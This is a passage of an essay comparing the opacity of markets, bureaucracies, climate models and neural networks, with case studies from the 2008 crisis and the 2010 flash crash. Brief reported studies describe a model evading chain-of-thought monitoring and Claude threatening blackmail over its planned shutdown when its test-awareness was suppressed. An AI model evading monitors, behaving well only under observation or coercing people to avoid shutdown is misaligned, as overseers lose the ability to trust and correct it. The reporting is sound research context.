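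The senior tranches of CDOs had no government insurance and turned out to have too little collateral, but investors treated them as safe because the rating agencies had given them top ratings. *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) describes how such confidence ends. Bad public news about the collateral makes it worthwhile for some investors to find out more. Others then fear trading with someone who knows more than they do, so trade shrinks.

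In July 2007 two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed after investing heavily in mortgage securities. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2009, covers the funds under the heading "It functioned fine up until one day it just didn't function".

Some people had understood an important part of the problem much earlier. Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) describes how the investor Michael Burry read the prospectuses of mortgage securities, concluded that many borrowers would default, and began betting against the securities in 2005. He didn't need to know which banks would suffer the losses.

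Senior managers often knew less than Burry about risks their own firms had taken. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, on tens of billions of dollars of CDOs. Some of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as soon as the CDOs fell in value, even if the CDOs were still making payments. Several top executives, including the chief executive and the chief risk officer, told the FCIC that they learned of these terms only when the demands for cash began in July 2007. AIG's model, which Gary Gorton had built as a consultant, did not track the CDOs' market value. The people who had negotiated the contracts could have explained the terms to the executives.

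No one seems to have known how losses would spread between firms. According to Haldane, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, traders believed it was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. Banks stopped lending to one another because they could not tell who would be hurt. Haldane said net payouts were only about $5 billion. The comparison is a little misleading, because the $5 billion appears to be what sellers of insurance against Lehman's own default paid out, whereas the $5 trillion covered all the swaps to which Lehman was a party. But no bank could have settled its fears by studying its own books. If it had 50 trading partners and each of those had 50 more, its safety depended on up to 2,500 relationships that it couldn't see.

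Investigators later reconstructed much of what had happened. A court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, spent over a year on Lehman and published more than 2,200 pages in March 2010. He found that Lehman had used an accounting device to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before reporting its figures for the second quarter of 2008. The FCIC interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reported in January 2011, but only six of its ten members endorsed its conclusions, and the other four published two rival explanations. In May 2012, nearly four years after Lehman failed, Cordell, Huang and Williams were still estimating the size of the market in subprime CDOs, which were backed by loans to risky borrowers (*Collateral Damage*, 2012).

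The crisis therefore shows that an institution can run without anyone understanding it. It is still true that every contract had people who knew what its terms meant, and that investigators with legal powers and several years could recover much of what had happened. They could establish who owed what to whom more easily than they could agree on why the crisis happened.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

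The 2008 financial crisis unfolded over months, but the most important events of 6 May 2010 took minutes. US share prices, already falling that day, dropped much further and then recovered most of the loss. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Shares in some large companies traded for a penny, and shares in others for $100,000.

The SEC and the regulator of futures markets took almost five months to publish their joint explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, an investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many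 of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The selling program followed a rule that its users could have explained in a sentence, but nobody at the time understood how it would interact with other firms' programs. In Humphreys' terms, the crash was opaque to everyone at 2:45 that afternoon but much less opaque to the regulators by the end of September.

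The regulators' report on the flash crash of May 2010 was incomplete. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he never meant to fill, including on the day of the crash. The report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but some economists doubt that his orders could have caused the crash. Experts still disagree about the cause, even though investigators had time-stamped records of the trades.

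### What the reforms changed

Haldane wanted regulators to map the links between financial firms, as engineers map an electricity grid. He also wanted more trades to go through central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers. A bank that trades this way has to worry only about whether the central counterparty is sound, not about thousands of hidden relationships. In one Bank of England simulation of a crisis, uncertainty about these relationships meant that the possible price of a credit default swap varied by 87 basis points (0.87 percentage points) when the seller had 50 trading partners. A central counterparty that was certain to pay reduced this range to zero.

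Governments adopted much of this programme. The G20 countries agreed in 2009 to send standardised derivatives through central counterparties and to have all derivatives trades reported to central databases. The US Congress wrote similar rules into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Since November 2016, SEC rules have required sellers of publicly registered mortgage securities to publish data on each loan. But banks had sold most CDOs privately, and these rules do not cover private sales. In 2023, 13 years after the Abacus case, the SEC also banned firms from betting against securities they had recently helped to create.

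Some responses relied on secrecy. During the crisis, central banks hid the names of banks that borrowed from their emergency facilities. Gorton and Ordoñez (2020) argue in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* that this can prevent runs because it raises investors' opinion of the average bank. This is compatible with Haldane's map if regulators see the details and depositors do not, but in 2008 regulators had not seen them either.

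The new rules still left gaps. Central counterparties have become so important that the failure of one could be worse than Lehman's, and Haldane had warned that central clearing works only if the counterparty itself is secure. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had made similar bets through several banks, and none of them could see the total. Deposit insurance also has limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The government then guaranteed all the deposits, as Britain had done with Northern Rock.

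After the 2010 crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a database that would track every order in US shares from start to finish, but firms began reporting to it only in 2020. The exchanges also introduced automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moved too far too fast. On the morning of 24 August 2015, trading was paused nearly 1,300 times under these rules. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held, partly because traders could not work out what the funds were worth without reliable prices for those shares.

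## What is hidden in an AI system and in a market or bureaucracy

The exchanges' database records what every trader did, but not why. Engineers have an even fuller record of a neural network. They can read every weight and follow every multiplication between an input and an output, yet they often still cannot say why the network produced that output. This is largely because of how the weights get their values.

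### How training sets the weights

Suppose a bank wants to detect card fraud. It builds a very small network that takes in two facts about each payment: whether the card is abroad and whether the customer's phone is abroad. Each is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The score should be 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. Both weights start at an arbitrary 0.5.

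The first training example is a genuine payment by a customer on holiday, whose card and phone are both abroad. Her payment scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, when it should score 0. The training program takes the square of this difference as the error, E, and changes each weight w by the rule

new w = old w − r × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as w increases, and r, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights fall to 0.3. The same payment now scores 0.6, which is still wrong but closer. In the next example, a stolen card is used abroad while its owner's phone is at home. This payment scores 0.3 and should score 1, so the program raises the card's weight to 0.44 and leaves the phone's weight unchanged.

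This network will never get everything right, however long the training lasts. To catch the stolen card abroad, the card's weight has to be 1. To catch a copied card in use at home while its owner is travelling, the phone's weight has to be 1 as well. But then the holidaymaker scores 2. Engineers get round this by putting extra units between the inputs and the score. Two such units, A and B, are enough here:

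- A = card + phone
- B = card + phone − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- score = A − 2B

If only the card or only the phone is abroad, A is 1, B is 0 and the score is 1. If both are abroad, A is 2, B is 1 and the score is 0. If both are at home, A, B and the score are all 0. So the network flags a payment whenever the card and the phone are apart, but none of its seven numbers (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −2) stands for "apart". To discover this, someone who had only the numbers would have to try all four combinations or work out how A and B cancel out.

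Training can arrive at numbers like these through many small corrections. A large language model is first trained in much the same way, with billions of weights, many layers of units and trillions of words of text. The right answer is whichever word comes next in the text. Engineers write the correction rule and choose the text, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.44, so nobody can later recall a reason for it.

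### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores. A company may keep its system secret. People outside the company may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or even skilled people with full access may be unable to understand it, because of how machine learning works and the scale at which companies use it. Burrell attributed this last form to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of variables and the way people reason.

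Banks and governments keep secrets too, and many people cannot read a balance sheet, so secrecy and lack of skill don't set AI apart. Opacity that remains even with full access to the system is a better candidate. Hayek's tin market is opaque because information is scattered. A neural network's numbers are all in one place, but it is infeasible to infer what follows from them. Institutions can have this problem as well. In theory, at least, the seller of rigged CDOs would be protected because buyers could not feasibly work out that they were rigged.

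Wood and Rebera (2026) go further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that machine-learning systems are usually opaque in practice, because they have too many weights and connections for anyone to examine, and often opaque in principle too. One reason they give is that such systems partly program themselves during training, possibly without human oversight. But nobody oversaw the development of English either, and linguists can still work out its grammar. Another is that people may not yet know the mathematics behind a system, but more research could remove that obstacle.

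It also matters what someone wants to see. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know about a program. The bank's fraud network can illustrate all of them:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program follows. Here the algorithm is to flag a payment if the card and the phone are apart.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, which here means knowing how A and B cancel out. A different network could follow the same rule with one unit that responds only to a card abroad on its own and another that responds only to a phone abroad on its own.
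- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. The phone's location might have been an hour out of date, for example.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. She gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Only run transparency would reveal this problem, and somebody could study the telescope's software for years without finding it.

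The engineers of a large neural network know the algorithm that trained it, and they can trace how each unit responds to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. But Creel points out that they don't know how much each unit contributed to the result or why the network classifies the image correctly. On this account, they can follow each step of the learned algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

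Hand-written programs can also be hard to understand. Climate modellers add patches that make a model run but have no basis in climate science, and Creel thinks these patches can obscure which algorithm the model follows. Cosmologists found errors in two standard software packages only when they compared the packages' results. When Weber's officials apply a rule whose purpose everyone has forgotten, they are in much the same position as modellers who inherit an old patch.

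A patch still differs from a weight, and Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* helps explain the difference. He distinguishes not seeing how a model operates from not seeing what it represents. The parts of a traditional scientific model represent something because a scientist chose them for that purpose. Similarly, someone drew the box marked "income" on an official form to stand for income. Nobody chooses what the units of a trained network will stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether they stand for anything.

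### What researchers can read inside a network

Some methods explain a system's output without examining its internal workings. Creel describes LIME, a program by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, which fits a simple weighted sum to a system's outputs. Applied to the stolen card abroad, a method of this kind would show that the card's location counted towards fraud and that a phone abroad would have counted against it. That is correct for that payment, but the reverse is true for a copied card at home. An accurate explanation of one decision can therefore give a false idea of the rule.

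Research on interpretability also tries to read the network itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network revises the list before passing it on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns in these lists that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later on. They studied Claude, a family of models made by the company Anthropic. For each layer they computed

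J = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub>/∂h<sub>layer</sub>

where h<sub>layer</sub> is the list at that layer and h<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change at the earlier layer would alter the end result. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, because they wanted patterns that generally lead to a word, whatever the text happens to be about. To read a list from the middle of the network, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step, which turns numbers into scores for words. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

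Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the reading partway through the network, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer, "8". To test whether the pattern for "spider" affected the answer or was only a by-product, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant". The model then answered "6". In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and this single change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

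These results recover part of an algorithm by showing that the model found the animal first and the number of legs second. Nobody could have learned this by reading the weights one at a time. But the patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at once and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model's multi-step reasoning almost entirely failed, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When they replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued it in good Spanish, using some process the method cannot read.

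Gurnee and colleagues say that their tool captures the underlying structure "only approximately and incompletely". Its basic version finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly meaningless. The company that did the research also makes the model, but it published the code, and a commentator reproduced a small example on an openly available model in *J-Space*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

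Companies also use a simpler method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought). OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.

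Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through some of its layers more than once so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard. How much people can see inside an AI system depends partly on what companies choose to build, and future systems may be harder to read than present ones even if the methods for reading them improve.

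### Markets, bureaucracies and machines as one class

Danzig (2022), a former US Navy secretary, argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that none of this should seem very strange. He points out that a single human mind can take in only so much information, and that people invented markets and bureaucracies, and later intelligent machines, to get around this limit. All three reduce the world to a narrow kind of input: prices in a market, entries on a form in a bureaucracy, digits in a machine. They then find patterns in these inputs without identifying what causes them.

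Danzig illustrates the difference between patterns and causes with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler spent four years trying to find the shape of the planets' orbits. He discovered that they were ellipses, but he didn't know why. Isaac Newton explained it two-thirds of a century later. Danzig thinks markets, junior officials and neural networks also detect patterns without explaining them. Their results come from so many inputs that people can seldom trace them. He doesn't think this is always a defect, because people wouldn't need a market if they could predict what it would do.

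The comparison with bureaucracies works only because Danzig leaves out the people at the top. He accepts that senior officials can add an understanding of causes, and citizens depend on a tax office that includes its lawyers and economists. His description of machines is also out of date. A network used the same internal pattern for "France" in four different kinds of question, much as it would use a concept, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that machines match patterns without forming concepts. Networks and whole bureaucracies may be more alike than he thought, but for a different reason than the one he gave.

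Even a sound comparison between AI and these institutions would not settle whether they differ in kind. Danzig begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that games are like members of a family, who share overlapping features. There need not be a single feature that they all share. Chess and football are both games, but learning to referee one does not prepare a person to referee the other.

Danzig's most useful idea is that the amount of opacity people can accept depends on their role. He describes four roles.

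A subject is someone the system assesses, such as an applicant for a driving licence. Danzig says that subjects rarely care how a system works as long as it works. They get angry when it leaves out something important about them, as when no option on an automated phone menu fits their problem. He concludes that they mind the system's opacity less than its failure to register relevant facts about them. This seems right for phone menus but less so for refused loans, where applicants want to know what counted against them.

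People choose to use a system for their own purposes. The driver of an automatic car doesn't know how the gearbox carries out her commands, and would gain little from finding out. Danzig thinks opacity hardly matters to users as long as they use a system in a standard way.

A partner has to combine the system's output with things the system cannot take into account. If a machine identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, an officer still has to consider whether the country is at war and what else he could do. He also needs to know how the machine tends to go wrong and that its output is only a probability. Danzig thinks partners should accept little opacity and need more training than users, just as pilots need more than drivers.

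Danzig wants overseers, those who design or regulate the system, to distrust it and face its complexity, although he doubts that they can ever remove all the opacity. He would have them manage machines the way superiors manage junior officials, instead of certifying them once. A new official has passed tests, but her superiors still review her work and give her more power or take it away depending on how she performs.

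Users can reasonably tolerate not understanding a system only if someone else is overseeing it. Insured savers can ignore their bank's loans because examiners check them. In 2007, investors relied on top ratings without understanding the securities behind them, and the agencies that should have been examining those securities had rated them wrongly. Danzig expects people's anxiety about AI to fade with familiarity, as it did with markets and bureaucracies. He may be right, but being familiar with top ratings gave investors no better reason to rely on them.

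In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) say that machine learning sorts people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and adjusts itself as it hands out opportunities, as a market does. But they think it hides the categories, which older bureaucracies usually left in view. People can knowingly accept a label, dispute it or change their behaviour only if they know how an institution has classified them, and officials may revise their categories in response.

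Their main example is credit in the United States. Lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see it. Lenders then switched to credit scores, which gave each person a number that was harder to dispute and harder for a group to organise against. Some lenders have since used machine learning to find much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. A borrower is unlikely to guess that this matters, and she has no obvious way to organise with others whose phones are often low on battery.

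Their history also shows that the loss of visibility began with ordinary statistics, before machine learning. Bureaucracies can hide their categories too, and Danzig mentions security clearances as an area where people find official decisions incomprehensible. So hidden categories fail the necessity test. But the remedies differ, because a security service's officials have words for their categories and could publish them, while a network may form a category that people have no word for, which even a willing company would have trouble publishing.

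Farrell returned to the comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), written with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They argue that people should think of large models mainly as a new way of using information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who relies on a chatbot is relying indirectly on the many people who wrote the text it learned from. The buyer of tin also relies on strangers, but a determined buyer could trace some of the traders behind a price and ask them what they knew. Training blends the contributions of millions of writers into the same weights, and usually nobody can say whose words lie behind an answer.

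### Asking the parts and rerunning the whole

Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan and an investigator wants to know why. If a neural network made the decision, and the bank gives her a copy along with the same software and data, she can enter the same application and get the same score. She can then add £1,000 to the man's income, or change his postcode, and leave everything else as it was. She can run ten thousand such tests overnight, and none will affect the next.

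Researchers can also change the inside of the network. Anthropic did this in a staged test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never tried to blackmail him, but before it had written anything, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the researchers' reading of its internal activity. When they suppressed these patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its earlier restraint may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. A bank examiner cannot remove a manager's knowledge that he is being examined and then repeat the examination to see whether he behaves differently.

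If three loan officers had refused the loan, the investigator would have to ask them why. They might tell her something that isn't on any form, such as that the applicant's employer was about to close. They could explain what a rule is for, admit a mistake or send her to a colleague who knows more. A unit in a network can't do any of this. But she cannot repeat the officers' decision under the same conditions. If she asks whether they would have approved the loan had the applicant earned more, they can only guess, and people sometimes give reasons other than their real ones.

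Institutions do allow some experiments. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Interviews with the employers would probably not have revealed this. But the experiment showed a pattern across many firms and could not show why a particular firm had turned down a particular applicant. An investigator with a copy of a neural network can run experiments on the specific decision she wants to understand.

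Markets are harder to investigate than a network or a committee. A trader can say why she sold, but no one person knows all the reasons for the price, and Danzig notes that newspapers regularly disagree about why shares moved the day before. An exchange could replay all the orders from 6 May 2010 and get the same trades, but it could not find out what would have happened without the $4.1 billion sale, because the other traders would have placed different orders.

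An AI system in use has some of the same difficulty. A video site's recommendations influence what people watch, and data on what they watch changes the recommendations. An investigator with a copy of the network can find out what it would have recommended to one person on one evening. They can't find out how a million people's tastes would have developed if it had recommended something else, because they can't copy the audience.

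AI systems also have people around them who can answer questions. Creel discusses programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some count previous arrests, and if the police arrest people of one race more readily than others for the same conduct, the estimates will be biased. Nobody could discover this by studying the algorithm or the code. An investigator has to ask the police how they made their arrests and the company how it collected its data.

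A chatbot will also answer questions about itself. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was processing a question about whether it had noticed an inserted thought, and its answer named lightning. So a model's account of itself can match something happening inside it. But most of the network's activity lies outside the patterns that support such answers, and an investigator would still have to check any particular answer by looking inside the network or running the model again.

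This contrast comes closer to a difference in kind than any that Danzig or Farrell and Fourcade describe. Anyone with the weights and the right equipment can copy a network of any size, but no one can copy a court with its judges' memories intact. A court does contain people who can give their reasons, which a unit in a network cannot do. So the evidence that can justify relying on a network comes mainly from tests, which are limited by the range of cases they cover, while the evidence for relying on an institution comes largely from testimony, whose value depends on the honesty and memory of the people who give it.

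Two things weaken the contrast. An outsider often gets neither sort of evidence, because the company keeps its weights secret and the loan officers won't talk to her. Institutions are also giving more of their work to software that cannot answer questions. Much of the trading on 6 May 2010 was between programs, and a bank that lets a neural network make its lending decisions has fewer loan officers to ask.

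### Speed and scale

Creel disagrees with Humphreys that speed helps make computations opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the log as soon as it has finished. The obstacle to understanding is the program's size. Someone doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 32 years to calculate a single word of output from a network with a billion weights, a small network by current standards.

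After the 32 years she would have the word and a complete record of the steps, but she might have no idea how the steps fitted together. With seven weights, four short calculations are enough to reveal the rule. This is a difference of degree, like the one between 200 photographs and two million, but it means that an overseer who can check a seven-weight network completely has to rely on tests, samples and partial readings for a network with a billion weights.

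Speed raises a separate problem, because a log does not help someone who has to intervene before the damage happens. Wood and Rebera give high-frequency trading as an example of a process too fast for any human to interrupt. High-frequency trading happens in a market, so speed does not separate AI from institutions either.

The pace at which AI systems change may be a bigger problem than the speed of any one calculation. Danzig notes that people developed ways to control markets and bureaucracies over centuries, as those institutions themselves developed, and he expects AI to leave much less time to do the same. Wood and Rebera add that a company may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The new order database received its first reports about ten years after the crash of May 2010, and a company that retrained its model every three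 months would have replaced it about forty times in that period.

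## Whether anyone understands the whole

People can't usefully review a system they can't understand, however slowly it changes. The most common argument that AI differs in kind from institutions is that nobody can understand AI. The card payer doesn't know how her bank screens payments for fraud, but an analyst at the bank does. A lawyer knows the card scheme's rules, and an engineer can repair the card reader. Between them, people understand every part of the system. A large neural network's decisions come from its weights, and nobody understands how the weights produce them.

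The 2008 financial crisis gives a reason to doubt this argument. Every contract had people who knew its terms, but no one knew how losses would spread from firm to firm. Understanding all the parts is not always enough to understand the whole, and working out when it is takes some logic.

### What three officials could work out together

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses defined several ways a group can know something. They were studying computer networks, in which each machine has only its own information and the messages it has received, but their definitions also apply to people.

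One of their examples is deadlock, in which every machine is waiting for another. Offices can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a woman needs signatures from a planning officer, a fire officer and a water engineer to open a café. Each official either signs at once or waits for one particular colleague to sign first. If the planning officer waits for the fire officer, the fire officer for the water engineer, and the water engineer for the planning officer, the café will never open. Each official knows what he or she does, but not whether the other two are waiting.

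Since each of the three either waits or doesn't, there are eight possible situations, and the permit is stuck in only one. The planning officer knows that she is waiting, which leaves four. In three of those, at least one of her colleagues signs at once and the permit eventually goes through, so she doesn't know that it is stuck. The other two are in the same position. If two of them talk, two situations remain, and the permit is stuck in only one. If all three talk, only the real situation is left, and they know that the permit is stuck.

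Halpern and Moses' definitions make this exact:

- **Individual knowledge.** Person i knows φ, written K<sub>i</sub>φ, if φ is true in every situation that i cannot tell apart from the real one.
- **Distributed knowledge.** Group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D<sub>G</sub>φ, if φ is true in every situation that no member of G can tell apart from the real one.

Distributed knowledge is what a single person would know if she had all the group members' information. The three officials have distributed knowledge that the permit is stuck, although none of them knows it. Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to somebody knowing "fact discovery", which here would take two phone calls.

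Suppose that for each part of an institution, some member knows how it works, and that some member knows how the parts fit together. If the behaviour of the whole follows from these facts, the members have distributed knowledge of how the whole behaves, even if none of them has ever thought about it. Someone who argues that relying on opaque AI is different in kind could then claim that people always have this knowledge of their institutions and never have it of a large neural network.

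### Knowing everything that follows

That claim fails because of an assumption in the logic. If someone knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then she knows ψ:

(K<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ K<sub>i</sub>(φ → ψ)) → K<sub>i</sub>ψ

This definition causes no problem for the café permit, because anyone who hears that all three officials are waiting can see what follows. But under the same definition, people also know conclusions that would take a billion steps to derive. The few rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win. Nobody has worked out the answer, but the definition implies that every beginner who has learned the rules knows it.

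Neural networks raise the same problem. Someone who has a network's weights and knows the input has facts that completely determine the output, so by Halpern and Moses' definition she knows the output without running the network. By the same definition, she knows every general truth about its behaviour, such as whether any payment from abroad could ever get a low fraud score. If a company published its weights, the network's behaviour would not be opaque to anyone who downloaded them. The definition therefore gives the wrong result, because it counts a permit office as opaque when its staff haven't spoken to each other, but not a published network that no one can explain.

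Halpern and Moses acknowledged that their definition attributes knowledge to a processor that has done no computation to obtain it, and ignores the processor's computing power. This suited one of their purposes, proving that some tasks are impossible, because if a machine that drew every possible conclusion still couldn't do a task, no real machine could. They added that a definition of knowledge meant to match what a processor can actually do often has to take its computing power into account.

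A logic designed for opaque algorithms doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, start from Humphreys' definition and treat an algorithm as opaque to someone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. A user of a face-recognition network might not know which pictures the company trained it on, or what its layers do. Or she might know that two photographs show the same person when the network classifies them as different people. In this logic, unlike Halpern and Moses', a person can have two pieces of evidence about a procedure and fail to put them together. But evidence for one thing still counts as evidence for everything it implies, so the difficulty returns when a single piece of evidence contains all the weights. The logic can represent a user's failure to understand a procedure, but not what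 prevents her from understanding it.

### Scattered information and infeasible inference

Scattered information can stop her, when the relevant facts are spread over many people, as with the café permit. So can infeasible inference, when all the facts are available but no one can work out what follows from them, as in chess. The test is whether one capable person could answer the question if given all the facts, an ordinary computer and a few years. If she could, the obstacle was scattered information.

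The remedies differ too. A meeting, a public register or a court order can bring scattered facts together. More disclosure doesn't help when people have the facts but can't feasibly work out what follows from them, though better mathematics or more computing sometimes does. For example, in 2007, after 18 years of on-and-off computing, a Canadian team proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

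The table applies this distinction to five systems. This classification is a proposal rather than a published one, and a different question about the same system could get a different answer.

| System and question | Are the facts scattered? | Could one person work out the answer from all the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Court: why did the jury convict? | Yes, among witnesses, lawyers and jurors | Usually |
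| Market: why has tin become more expensive? | Yes, among thousands of traders | Roughly, but probably not why it costs exactly what it does |
| Rigged CDO: does it hold too many bad mortgages? | Partly, because the seller keeps a list of them | Yes with the seller's list, but not from the published terms |
| Climate model: which part causes an error? | Yes, among many specialists | Disputed |
| Large neural network: why did it produce this output? | Not much, because the weights are in one place | Usually not, or only in part |

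The court is more complicated than the table shows, because its rules forbid the jury to use some of the facts. In an example from the London School of Economics (LSE) blog post *Who Knows?*, every juror has heard from a reliable source that the defendant caused an accident, but the judge tells them to ignore it because hearsay is inadmissible. Each juror knows that the defendant is guilty, but the jury as a body does not. Halpern and Moses' definitions don't allow this, because under them a group has distributed knowledge of anything that any member knows. To explain why such a jury acquitted, a lawyer would have to look at the rules of evidence as well as what the jurors knew.

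*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a rigged CDO that looks much more like a neural network. The buyer has all the published terms and still can't feasibly work out whether the seller has cheated. But the seller has a list of the bad mortgages, and with that list the buyer could check every CDO in minutes. The company that trains a neural network usually has no such list. This supports a difference in kind, unless people have also built systems, part by part, for which nobody has the equivalent of that list.

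### Climate models

A climate model may be a system that no one understands as a whole. It is a program rather than an institution, but people write it by hand, and institutions build and depend on it. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), such a model has over a million lines of code and combines knowledge from dozens of fields, and none of the scientists who work on it understands all of it. So far, this shows only that the knowledge is scattered among many people.

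Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, think the problem goes deeper. They argue that "analytic understanding" of a climate model, meaning the ability to tell how much each sub-model, such as those for clouds or land, contributes to its successes and failures, is extremely difficult or even impossible. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons before criticising them. The sub-models affect one another continually while the program runs, so nobody can test each one separately and add up the results. Programmers also put in kludges, untidy patches like those Creel described, which become hard to remove once other code depends on them. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that anyone who builds a complex simulation has to use some kludges. If he and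 Winsberg are right, people can understand every part of a program as they write it without any of them being able to explain the whole.

O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg exaggerate the difficulty of tracing a climate model's errors to its parts. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times with different settings and traced the problem mainly to the parts that produce clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that this doesn't show exactly how much of the error came from the clouds, but O'Loughlin points out that the same objection would apply to any diagnosis. He blames the difficulty more on the practice of comparing dozens of models from different institutions, now that knowledge of each model is spread among a growing number of experts.

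Lenhard and Winsberg in effect blame inferences that can't feasibly be made, while O'Loughlin blames scattered information. The 300 runs support O'Loughlin about that error, but one success doesn't show that scientists can trace most errors. *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) calls it "no easy task" to find out why some of the latest models gave the wrong figure for how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

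The scientists used much the same method as someone investigating a neural network, changing one thing and running the program again. But they knew where to look, because somebody had written a part of the program to represent clouds.

The five systems therefore don't divide neatly into institutions and AI. In a large network, the facts are typically all in one place, but nobody can feasibly make the inferences from them. This is less common in institutions, though a tax code comes close. Every clause is public, but nobody has worked out all the ways the clauses combine, which is why accountants keep finding loopholes. A network with seven weights has neither kind of opacity.

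The argument that somebody understands each part of an institution also depends on what counts as a part. Any engineer understands a single unit of a neural network, since it only multiplies and adds, but she doesn't know what the unit is for. Most parts of a bank do have someone who knows what they are for, which greatly helps an investigator in practice. That isn't true of every institution, since Weber's judges and lawyers apply some laws without knowing what the laws are for.

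### When a group understands something

Halpern and Moses' definitions concern knowing facts, which differs from understanding why they are true. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd (2019) asks whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands. On his account, understanding something requires an accurate picture of it and of the reasons for it, and a grasp of how the two are connected. People who have this grasp can typically explain the thing in their own words and draw conclusions about similar cases.

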